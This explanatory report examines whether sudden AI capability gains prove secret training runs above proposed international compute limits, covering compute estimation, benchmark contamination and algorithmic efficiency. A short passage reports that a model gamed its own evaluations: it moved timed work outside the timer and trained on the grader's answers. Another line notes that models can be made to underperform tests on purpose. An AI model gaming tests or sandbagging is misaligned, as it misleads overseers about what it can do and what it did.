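# Innocent explanations for sudden AI capability gains that look like secret large training runs

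## Compute limits and the inference from capability to compute

A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on the computation used to train a single AI model. Researchers have proposed such limits as a way for rival states, especially the United States and China, to halt or supervise the development of the most powerful systems. As of December 2026 no such agreement is in force. Under one, the parties would watch each other's models and data centres, and eventually one of them would probably release a system far better than its record suggested it could build. Its rivals would suspect a covert run, meaning a hidden training run above the limit. But a sudden gain in capability can have other causes, several of which don't involve breaking the limit. Judging how much a gain proves requires understanding what training compute is, why capability has tended to rise with it, and what can substitute for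 it.

### Training runs and training compute

A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. A training run sets those numbers. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of one. The computer feeds these to the model, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts the parameters to shrink the error. Pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later stages adjust the parameters further and also count as training. One example is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results.

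Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that all this takes. Making a prediction costs roughly two operations per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which brings the total to six:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, D is the number of training tokens, and N is the number of active parameters, since some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, checked the formula against Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. With about 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. A detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6 percent.

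An outsider can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the duration of the run and the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Meta trained Llama on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent of peak, which is in the middle of the usual range, Llama's 3.8 × 10^25 operations would take about 67 days. An outsider who knows the size of the cluster and the weeks available can therefore put an upper bound on a model's training compute without knowing anything about its design.

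Capability has tended to rise with training compute because prediction error falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from a standard form of this regularity, known as a scaling law:

L = E + a/N^α + b/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of prediction error. E is the part of the error that no amount of training removes, and the other two terms are the errors from a finite model and finite data. Each shrinks by a constant factor with every tenfold increase in N or D, respectively. Steady improvement therefore requires multiplying compute, and a large improvement requires a large multiple. This is the main reason a leap in ability looks, at first sight, like evidence of a very big training run.

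The link between loss and useful ability is weaker. Erben and colleagues report that compute helps predict average performance across many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any single task. They also find that the correlation between pretraining compute and capability has weakened as developers have put more work into later training stages and into how a finished model runs.

### Why the proposals cap compute

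These proposals limit the amount of arithmetic used in training as a stand-in for what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) states a preference for limiting capability itself, but notes that nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do before training it, and that a rule that applies only once the model exists may apply too late. Capabilities are also still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, according to the *Summary* of verification mechanisms from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2026). A developer can also train or prompt a model to do badly on a test on purpose.

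Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is quantifiable and correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. The last point rests on physical scale, since a frontier training run needs thousands of specialised chips, a lot of power and weeks or months of coordinated operation. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls such a run "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can generate evidence before the model is complete.

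Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call compute a very imperfect proxy for risk and argue that it should not determine whether a risky activity may go ahead. Existing law mostly follows that advice. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and places extra duties on its developer, but it does not forbid the training run. A compute limit relies on compute much more heavily, because it forbids any run above the limit.

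Two proposals show what such a regime might look like. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Scher and colleagues say the political will for the treaty does not yet exist.

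Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, describes a looser agreement between the same two countries. Each would declare in advance any training run above a specified size on covered chips, and an undeclared or unmonitored run of that kind would be a breach. The agreement is meant to provide warning, so both countries could continue development, and the threshold would limit only what each could train in secret. He presents it as a reference case for thinking about verification and assumes that both governments want to reduce strategic surprise. Neither arrangement is in force.

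The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is low by current standards. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development, puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate ones of around 10,000. But a much smaller cluster could exceed the ceiling, since a thousand H100s running at 40 percent of peak would pass 10^24 FLOP in about a month. The draft tries to close this gap by requiring every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to sit in a declared and monitored facility. By the draft's figures, sixteen such chips need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, so they would need roughly two years to reach 10^24.

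That requirement works only if the parties find the medium-sized clusters. A government that doubts it has found them all has a reason to study its rival's models for signs of clusters its inspectors missed.

Some recent proposals would limit capability rather than compute. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued for perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a shared metric to inform safety standards (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Eight days later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable their systems become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A capability limit would apply even to a company that reached it through better methods. A compute limit restricts only the computing power used, so a sudden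 gain in capability may have a lawful cause.

### Effective compute

The relation between the input and the output can be written compactly. Let A stand for the efficiency with which a developer uses its training compute, relative to some reference year or method. Effective compute is then

C_eff = A × C

If A is 1, the developer's method is as efficient as the reference method. If A is 10, each operation achieves as much as ten under the reference method.

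Ho and colleagues give this a precise meaning for pretraining. They treat better methods as if they enlarged the model and the dataset. After t years of progress, a model with N parameters performs like one with N × exp(g_N × t) parameters, and D tokens do the work of D × exp(g_D × t) tokens, where g_N and g_D are the yearly rates of improvement. Putting both into the six-times formula gives

C_eff ≈ exp((g_N + g_D) × t) × 6ND

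The exponential factor is A and the rest is C. On their data, which end in 2023, A doubled about every eight months.

Suppose a country has been training models with a compute C of 5 × 10^23 FLOP, half of the draft treaty's ceiling, at an efficiency A of 1. It then releases a model whose performance matches an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The country may have kept its old methods and multiplied C by ten, in which case it used five times the permitted compute, or it may have kept C the same and multiplied A by ten, in which case it complied. The scaling law predicts the same loss for both models, so someone who sees only the performance can infer the product A × C but not either factor.

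The formula simplifies by treating A and C as independent, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that much of the measured gain in efficiency depends on the scale of training. Some methods deliver their full benefit only in large runs. A developer held to a low compute limit might get less from a new method than its published gains suggest, which gives some support to a rival's suspicion of a secret large run.

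Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, an economic model of AI automation, suggest that better algorithms may reduce the compute needed to reach abilities that some model already has faster than they extend the frontier. If so, efficiency is a more plausible explanation when a country catches up with its rivals than when it overtakes everyone. They still consider effective compute a useful enough abstraction to build on, and it is useful here too, as long as A is not treated as a fixed number that an outsider can look up.

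### The suspicious observer's argument

Estimating training compute from performance is already an established practice. Erben and colleagues suggest it as a check on developers' declarations under the AI Act. A regulator would use scaling laws to infer compute from performance and investigate any model that performs unusually well for its reported compute. Epoch AI has used a version of this method for models whose developers disclose too little. For each benchmark, it fits a curve to the scores of models with known training compute, then uses the curve to find the compute that corresponds to the score of the model in question. It takes the median across benchmarks as its estimate.

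When Epoch AI tested the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.0. That is accurate enough to tell a run at the proposed ceiling from one a hundred times larger, but not to establish a breach by a factor of two or three. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, one of the test cases, was trained with 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is right at the draft treaty's ceiling. The method estimated 4.6 × 10^24, so the model would have appeared to use almost five times the permitted compute.

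These errors also come from fairly favourable conditions. Epoch AI chose reference models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, since an older, less efficient set would have inflated the estimates. It declined to apply the method to reasoning models, which use extra computation while answering. It also left out Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro, reasoning that algorithmic progress since the reference models would make its compute look larger than it was. A capability jump that alarms a treaty partner is likely to involve a new model and perhaps a new method, the cases in which the estimate is least reliable.

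Set out in full, the argument from a capability jump to a covert run has three premises:

1. The rise in scores is a real jump in ability.
2. A jump that large needs more training compute.
3. Lawful compute could not have supplied it.

If all three premises are true, the party must have trained above the limit without declaring it. The argument is valid, so the remaining question is whether the premises are true.

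A model's test scores can rise with little or no gain in ability. Test questions may have leaked into the training data, the developer may have tuned the model to the test, or the test conditions may have changed. Earlier tests may also have understated what the previous model could do, so the new score may reflect an ability that model already had.

A real jump may have come from something other than training compute. Better algorithms and better data raise A. A modest amount of reinforcement learning may greatly improve a model that pretraining has already prepared. The developer may also have left the parameters alone and used more inference compute (computation at the time of answering) or added scaffolding (software that gives the model tools, memory or repeated attempts). Or it may have become better at elicitation, which means drawing out capabilities a model already has.

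A capability jump that did take more training compute may still have been legal. A country whose last model used 10^23 FLOP can train the next one with almost ten times as much and stay under a ceiling of 10^24. It may have an exemption, since the draft treaty lets its technical body authorise larger runs for purposes such as medical technology. It may have added a small amount of permitted training to a model that had already received a very large amount before the agreement. Or it may have used distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, so that a small run benefits from a large run done earlier or by someone else.

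An observer will usually be less than certain of each premise, and the doubts compound. Someone who is 80 percent sure that the jump is real, 80 percent sure that a real jump of that size needed more training compute, and 80 percent sure that any such compute exceeded the lawful supply should be only about 51 percent sure that all three hold. That figure reflects the support from this argument alone. Showing that a premise is false removes one reason for suspicion but does not clear the party, which could make a real advance in efficiency and run a covert cluster in the same year.

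### What "innocent" means

From here on, an innocent explanation is a cause of a capability jump that does not involve breaching the compute limit. Such an explanation does not imply that the model is safe, because better algorithms can make a model as dangerous as a larger training run can.

A developer that stayed within a compute limit may still have broken other rules. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues restricts research into more efficient algorithms as well as large runs, because capability could still rise through one if only the other were limited. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list. Under that treaty, a country that attributed its jump to a new training algorithm might clear itself of exceeding the compute limit while admitting that it broke the research rules. The same explanation would be a complete defence under an agreement like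 Daley's reference case, which covers only the declaration of large runs.

Whether an explanation is innocent also depends on what computation counts under the agreement. AlphaGo Zero, the system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, is an extreme example. By Erben and colleagues' figures, it used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move in its practice games and only about 10^11 to learn from that move. They would count both, since the practice games were an inseparable part of the training. If only the learning step counted, the run would be recorded as several hundred times smaller. They would leave out the computation other models used to generate reusable training data, although the AI Act's recitals list generating such data among the activities that count. Unless two governments had settled these rules beforehand, they could agree on every fact about a training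 run and still disagree about whether it broke the limit.

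## Whether a jump in scores is a jump in ability

Inferring a secret training run from a jump in scores starts with the assumption that the model's ability rose too. The scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and they can be misleading in ways that put a new model far above the old trend. Before treating a jump as evidence of a secret run, an observer has to establish how large the real gain is.

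### Measuring models on one scale

Each benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Weak models score close to zero on a hard one and strong models close to 100 percent on an easy one, so no single benchmark can track progress over many years. Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index relies on item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each test together. In its standard form,

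expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (ability − difficulty)))

Here k measures how sharply a benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they have no test in common, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150.

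In Epoch AI's data to December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro leads with a score of 154.0, but its error range runs from 151.5 to 158.4. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152.0, and its range overlaps most of Gemini's. The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year, so Gemini's range spans more than five months of progress.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability in human working time instead. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to complete more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model is predicted to succeed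 half the time on tasks that take skilled professionals two hours. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

The errors on this measure are larger. METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and they have widened because the newest models complete most of the tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable, since models tend to fail on the same tasks, but METR still thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10 or 20 percent above the previous best. Horizons also differ between fields by orders of magnitude, so a jump in software is weak evidence of a jump in other work.

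### Contaminated and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, was a standard test of coding ability for about eighteen months. Each problem gives a model a real bug report from one of twelve open-source Python projects and asks for a fix. Hidden tests check the fix. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had assembled the set, stopped reporting scores on it and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

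One reason was contamination. The problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per problem to find out what they had memorized. Each model reproduced the original fix or precise details for some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identifier.

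The tests were also faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. Many tests required something the problem never mentioned, such as a particular name for a new function, so a correct fix could fail.

These two faults make each other worse. A flawed test fails a model that works only from the bug report, while a model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unmentioned detail and pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, it used its memory of the project's release history to identify a parameter that the tests required. Skill and memory both raise the score, and on these problems memory may raise it more.

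The audit implies that about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the set, were nearly unsolvable by ordinary means, so a score far above 84 percent needs an explanation. Six weeks after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reported 93.9 percent for its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Much of that rise may be skill, but some may be memory or good guesses about what the hidden tests required, and nobody can tell from the score how much each contributed.

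Test conditions also affect scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed", records a February 2026 upgrade to the software around the models and to the limits on how much text they could process. The same models scored significantly higher after the upgrade.

Models can also inflate their own scores by cheating. Anthropic's system card (the technical report released with a new model) for Mythos Preview describes two tricks that the company had not seen before in these tests. When asked to make a program run faster, the model moved the work to a part of the program outside the timer. In a task to forecast a series of numbers, it found the answers the grader would use and trained its forecasting model on them. Anthropic checks every transcript and excluded these attempts. A foreign government that reads only the published score has to trust that the developer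 checked for cheating and excluded it.

Private tests written after a model's training are the best protection against contamination. A model that has merely memorised answers will do well on the old public test but gain little on the new one. An observer needs access to the model to make that comparison, though, and a rival might not grant it.

### Gradual gains that look sudden

Some jumps come from real gains that built up slowly. Many benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified among them, give credit only for complete success. Suppose a task has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and any mistake is fatal. If the steps are independent, the chance of finishing is

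P = p^n

A model that is 90 percent reliable at each step of a 20-step task succeeds about 12 percent of the time, while one that is 99 percent reliable succeeds about 82 percent of the time. That is a substantial improvement in reliability, but it can come in small stages. If each new model halves the error rate, from 10 percent to 5, 2.5 and then 1.25, the success rate goes from 12 percent to 36, 60 and 78. On a 100-step task the same four models would score roughly 0, 1, 8 and 28 percent, so an observer would see two failures followed by what looks like a sudden breakthrough.

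ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, scores the same attempts by both partial progress and complete success. It asks a model to exploit 41 known flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and it tracks progress toward full control through 16 milestones. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports that the average number of milestones reached rose from 5.56 for Opus 4.8 to 10.14 for Opus 5, a little less than double, while the number of complete exploits rose from 2 to 99. The number of complete exploits matters more to anyone defending a browser, since an attacker needs one to take full control. But someone who used that fiftyfold increase to estimate how much better the model had become would badly overestimate the improvement, and so how much extra compute it might have needed.

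Saturation can have a similar effect. Once the best models score close to 100 percent, a benchmark can no longer measure their progress, and the accumulated gain appears all at once when evaluators move to harder tests. Mythos Preview solved every challenge that Anthropic ran from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. Most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's collection were too easy for the model, so few were left for estimating its position on a general scale.

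Release schedules can also produce a jump. A developer that improves by one index point a month but publishes nothing for a year will appear to leap twelve points when it releases its next model. An observer can partly correct for this by dividing the gain by the time since the last release, but developers usually keep the date they finished a model private. If a developer releases several models together, outsiders also can't tell the order in which it made them. Anthropic, for example, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from general release. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, dates the model's first internal use to 24 February. On 16 April Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to the public and acknowledged that it was weaker than Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026). Anyone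 who could test only public models would have underestimated Anthropic's best model.

### The acceleration of 2024

A capability jump is a departure from a trend, but the trend itself can change. Epoch AI took the best index score at each date from December 2021 to December 2025 and tested whether one straight line or two joined lines fit the scores better. The best fit was two lines that meet at 8 April 2024. The best score rose by about 8 points a year before that date and about 15 points a year afterwards, which Epoch AI reports as a 90 percent acceleration.

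The bend is fairly well supported, but its size and date are uncertain. Only 17 models set a new record in those four years. When Epoch AI resampled the data, the two-line model beat the single line 80 to 90 percent of the time, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The 90 percent interval is 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. Epoch AI did not test a smooth curve, which might fit as well as a sharp bend. Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up, by about 40 percent in October 2024.

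Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The match is loose, because OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after the best estimate of when the acceleration began and shortly after the end of the interval. The October date from METR's data fits better. Neither match establishes a cause, and developers were also increasing their training compute during these years.

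Even so, the episode shows that an outdated baseline can mislead. By the end of 2025, the best score was about 12 points above the earlier trend. Under a compute limit, an observer still using that trend would have suspected several companies at once. A change shared by many developers is more likely to come from methods that spread between them than from one developer's hidden cluster.

### Claude Mythos Preview

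The Mythos jump was smaller than that, but it came from one company in two months. Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of Epoch AI's index, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its frontier had risen in a nearly straight line, by about 13.6 points a year, through Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic later calculated that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or roughly five months ahead of it. If anything, the six weeks of internal use before the announcement make the lead look smaller, since the line would have risen about 1.6 points in that time.

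Anthropic also compared the rate of improvement before and after a chosen breakpoint. The later rate was 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier one, depending on the breakpoint. The highest figure comes from putting the break at Opus 4.6, which bases the later rate on two models released two months apart. Anthropic called the error bars on Mythos Preview quite large and warned that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could change the result. For comparison, its 95 percent range for the later Mythos 5 extends about four points either side of the estimate, so a lead of 5.8 points is larger than that margin, but not by much.

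METR's time-horizon measure cannot settle whether Mythos Preview was a jump in ability. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives Opus 4.6 a horizon of 12 hours and quotes METR's finding that Mythos Preview could manage "at least" 16, close to the limit of what METR could test. That figure is a lower bound with no useful upper bound, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, two months of progress would have raised the horizon from 12 hours to about 17, so the lower bound is consistent with no jump at all.

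Other tests make it likely that the jump was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. Anthropic also reported results from an outside tester who used an unpublished machine learning problem, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The observer's first premise therefore probably holds here, for a gain of several months.

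The cause is much less clear. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It withheld the details as "research-sensitive" and gave more of them only to external reviewers. It was investigating whether AI had begun to speed up AI research, not whether the model used more compute. A research advance can make training more efficient or make a larger run worthwhile. A treaty partner would learn little from the published explanation.

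Opus 4.7, released nine days after Mythos Preview was announced, scored about one point above the old trend line, which is within the margin of error. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as evidence that Mythos led because it was larger. His reasoning is plausible, since a general improvement in methods might have raised both models' scores. But Anthropic may have settled the design of Opus 4.7 before such an improvement was ready.

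Later models complicate the size explanation. Opus 4.8 stayed on the old trend line, but in July Opus 5 scored 162.1, within the margin of error of Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic saw no sign of further acceleration but called the evidence inconclusive. In September it put Mythos 5.1 at 162.0, again about the same. This looks more like a single step than a permanently faster pace. An Opus model also matched Mythos within months, whether through better methods, a larger training run or both.

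Anthropic has not published the training compute or parameter count of Mythos Preview. The claim that it was much larger than the Opus models is an inference, and the figure of about 10^27 FLOP that circulated among commentators was a guess. A run of that size would have been twice as large as Grok 4's and roughly in line with the industry's long-term growth in compute. Users also drew conclusions about Anthropic's compute from how its models behaved. Axios reported speculation that the company had deliberately weakened its public models, perhaps to free scarce compute for Mythos, and Anthropic denied that any of its changes served that purpose. After months of close attention to the model, there is good evidence that effective compute rose, but no public evidence of how much of the rise came from physical compute (C) and how much from algorithmic efficiency (A).

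## Better algorithms and better data

The suspicious observer's second premise is that a large jump in ability needs more training compute. Anyone who denies this has to show that algorithmic efficiency, the factor A in effective compute, could have risen enough in the time available. Estimates of its growth range from about 1.6× to 60× a year. Much of that spread comes from studies measuring different things, so the right figure depends on whether the suspected party has matched a rival's model or passed every existing model.

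### How a better method saves compute

Researchers rate a training method by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same benefit. If an old method needs 10^22 FLOP to reach a certain loss and a new one needs half that, the gain is 2×.

The biggest gain on record came from a change of architecture, the arrangement of calculations inside a model. Until 2017 the standard design for language was the LSTM, which processes text one token at a time and compresses everything it has read into a memory of fixed size. The transformer replaced it and lets every token draw directly on all the tokens before it. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained small models of both kinds. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach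 a harder one. The transformer's error falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage widens with scale.

An optimiser is the rule that turns a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. Muon, a recent optimiser, evens out each adjustment so that a few strong directions don't dominate. It came out of a public contest to train a small model as fast as possible, and METR (2026) notes that the Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it. Gains from better optimisers tend to be modest. In the MIT experiments, the choice of optimiser made less than a 2× difference.

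Sparse expert layers, also called mixture of experts, save compute by using only a small part of a model at a time. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion on any one token. By the six-times formula, training it takes about a tenth as much compute as training an ordinary model of the same size on the same text. The ordinary model would be better, though, so the real gain is smaller. Gundlach and colleagues take a figure of 2× from earlier work. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two studies with much higher figures, 7× at 10^22 FLOP and 20× at 10^20. The size of the gain differs between the two studies, but in both it grows with scale. DeepSeek built its best-known models around such layers.

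Lower numerical precision mainly saves time rather than FLOP. A chip that handles numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 can do roughly twice as many operations per second, but the training run still needs about as many operations. FlashAttention, a way of computing a transformer's attention step that moves less data through memory, also saves mainly time. Neither helps a developer stay under a limit counted in FLOP, but both can mislead an outsider who estimates training compute from the number of chips and the length of the run. If the outsider assumes 16-bit speeds and the developer trained in 8 bits, the outsider's upper bound could be half the true figure.

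The combined gain from several improvements can also be smaller than the product of their separate gains. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all the changes they had tested, the total gain over the LSTM was 7.9×, although the individual gains multiplied to 21.7×. So a government that explains a jump by listing five improvements worth 2× each has probably not shown a gain of 32×.

### Estimates of the pace

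The most cited estimate, from Ho and colleagues, is that efficiency doubled every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a little under 3× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 5.3×. The estimate is based on about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 with published scores for predicting the text of Wikipedia articles or of the Penn Treebank, an older standard collection.

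The real uncertainty is larger. Using updated data, Anson Ho, the first author, gave an interval of 1.5× to 64× per year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). He also conceded that the method is flawed because it treats all developers as equally efficient at any given date. Parker Whitfill, a critic of the estimate, has argued that this could make the result much too high or too low.

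Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find the improvements behind the estimate. Compounded from 2012 to 2023, the rate found by Ho and colleagues implies a gain of about 22,000×. The Gundlach group's own experiments accounted for less than 10× of this at small scale, and published figures for other improvements brought the total to less than 100×. They closed most of the gap by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers gave a 352× gain. Another 3.7× came from Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 finding that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on. All other improvements gave 2.6×. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year.

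On this account, efficiency rose quickly for a decade mainly because developers kept using two discoveries at increasing scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) estimates that the efficiency gains that don't depend on scale are about 9 percent a year. However, the evidence for extrapolating to larger scales is thin. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI objects that the conclusion extends the results across about five orders of magnitude. The experiments also left out reinforcement learning and most work on data.

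If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a compute limit would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of compute. Forethought, using figures from an earlier version of their paper, calculates that holding compute at 10^18 FLOP would have lengthened the doubling time of efficiency from about 7 months to about 13. The draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP is far less restrictive. Developers at that ceiling could all benefit greatly from transformers and Chinchilla scaling, but none could gain more by training at a larger scale, so any later jump in efficiency would have to come from something new. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) distinguishes methods that help mainly in large runs from those that help at any scale, and concludes from small experiments that limits on hardware would slow progress without stopping all algorithmic gains.

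Byrnes goes further in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argues that three well-known claims, which all put the halving time at 6 to 8 months, describe three different things. He attributes the result of Ho and colleagues mostly to the growing advantage of transformers over LSTMs. He suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, counts some improvements twice in his claim of 4× a year. The third claim concerns the price of using a finished model. Byrnes thinks it is about right, but that the fall in price comes mostly from distillation. Apart from the transformer, he credits changes to the core learning method with only about a 10× improvement since 2018.

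Byrnes says he is not an expert on the subject, and his figure relies heavily on the MIT experiments. Commenters replied that those experiments tested about half a dozen changes, while recent models combine dozens. His own check also shows that the total saving can be large even if the core algorithms have changed little. OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. By early 2026, a small open project called nanochat could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73. The cost fell by a factor of about 600 in seven years, partly because hardware got cheaper and partly, Byrnes believes, because training text got much better.

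### Catching up and moving the frontier

The estimates so far are all attempts to track efficiency over a long period. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher of MIRI, the first author of the draft treaty, looked more narrowly at how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls once some model has reached that level. He calls this catch-up progress. Frontier progress is the rate at which better methods raise the highest level anyone can reach with a given amount of compute. It is much harder to measure because it depends on how well older methods would have performed in runs that nobody carried out.

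Scher took scores from an index that averages ten benchmarks and divided them into levels. For each level, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, using data from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed to reach a level fell by a median of 16× a year across levels, and by about 60× a year in an average weighted by his confidence in each level. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×.

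Rohin Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the method. He first argued that the result came from two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. Scher removed both and still got 16× for the median and 44× for the weighted average, and Shah withdrew the point. His other objections are harder to answer. The rates for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year, which suggests the method is very noisy. Developers have also become better at tuning models to benchmarks, and recent models often use more computation while answering, which the method doesn't count. But Shah agreed that 3× was too low a rate for catching up to existing models. For the year to September 2026, Scher predicted a twentyfold fall in the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's models, and Shah's central forecast was about thirteenfold.

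The practical difference between these rates is easiest to see as a delay. If the compute needed for a fixed level of ability falls by a factor r each year, a developer can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute after

t = 12 × ln(10) / ln(r) months

At 3× a year that takes about 25 months, at 20× about 9, and at 60× about 7.

| Source | What the figure describes | Gain per year | Months to offset a tenfold disadvantage |
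|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Pretraining, 2012–2023, rebuilt from experiments | 2.1× | 37 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining, 2012–2023, fitted to published scores | about 3× | 25 |
| Epoch AI | All training, Ho's best guess in 2026 | 10× | 12 |
| Scher | Catching up, median level | 16× | 10 |
| Scher | Catching up, overall judgement | 20× | 9 |
| Scher | Catching up, weighted average | 60× | 7 |

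Suppose a country that trains at the draft treaty's ceiling releases a model as good as one that a rival trained with ten times the compute a year earlier. An observer who expects the compute needed for a given capability to fall 3× a year would think this came more than a year too soon, while one who expects 20× would have predicted it three months earlier. The disagreement grows with the compute gap. Grok 4's estimated training compute was 500 times the ceiling, and a country training at the ceiling would need nearly six years to match it at 3× a year but only about eighteen months at 60×. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites the range from 3× to 60× and concludes that a fixed ceiling would eventually allow dangerous models.

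Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with its Qwen3-30B-A3B, which came out about seven and a half months later and used roughly a tenth of the training compute. The newer model did better when it could reason at length before answering. After pretraining alone, the two performed about equally on a different set of tests. Extended reasoning may therefore explain the newer model's lead, but better pretraining had already cut the compute needed to match the older model to about a tenth.

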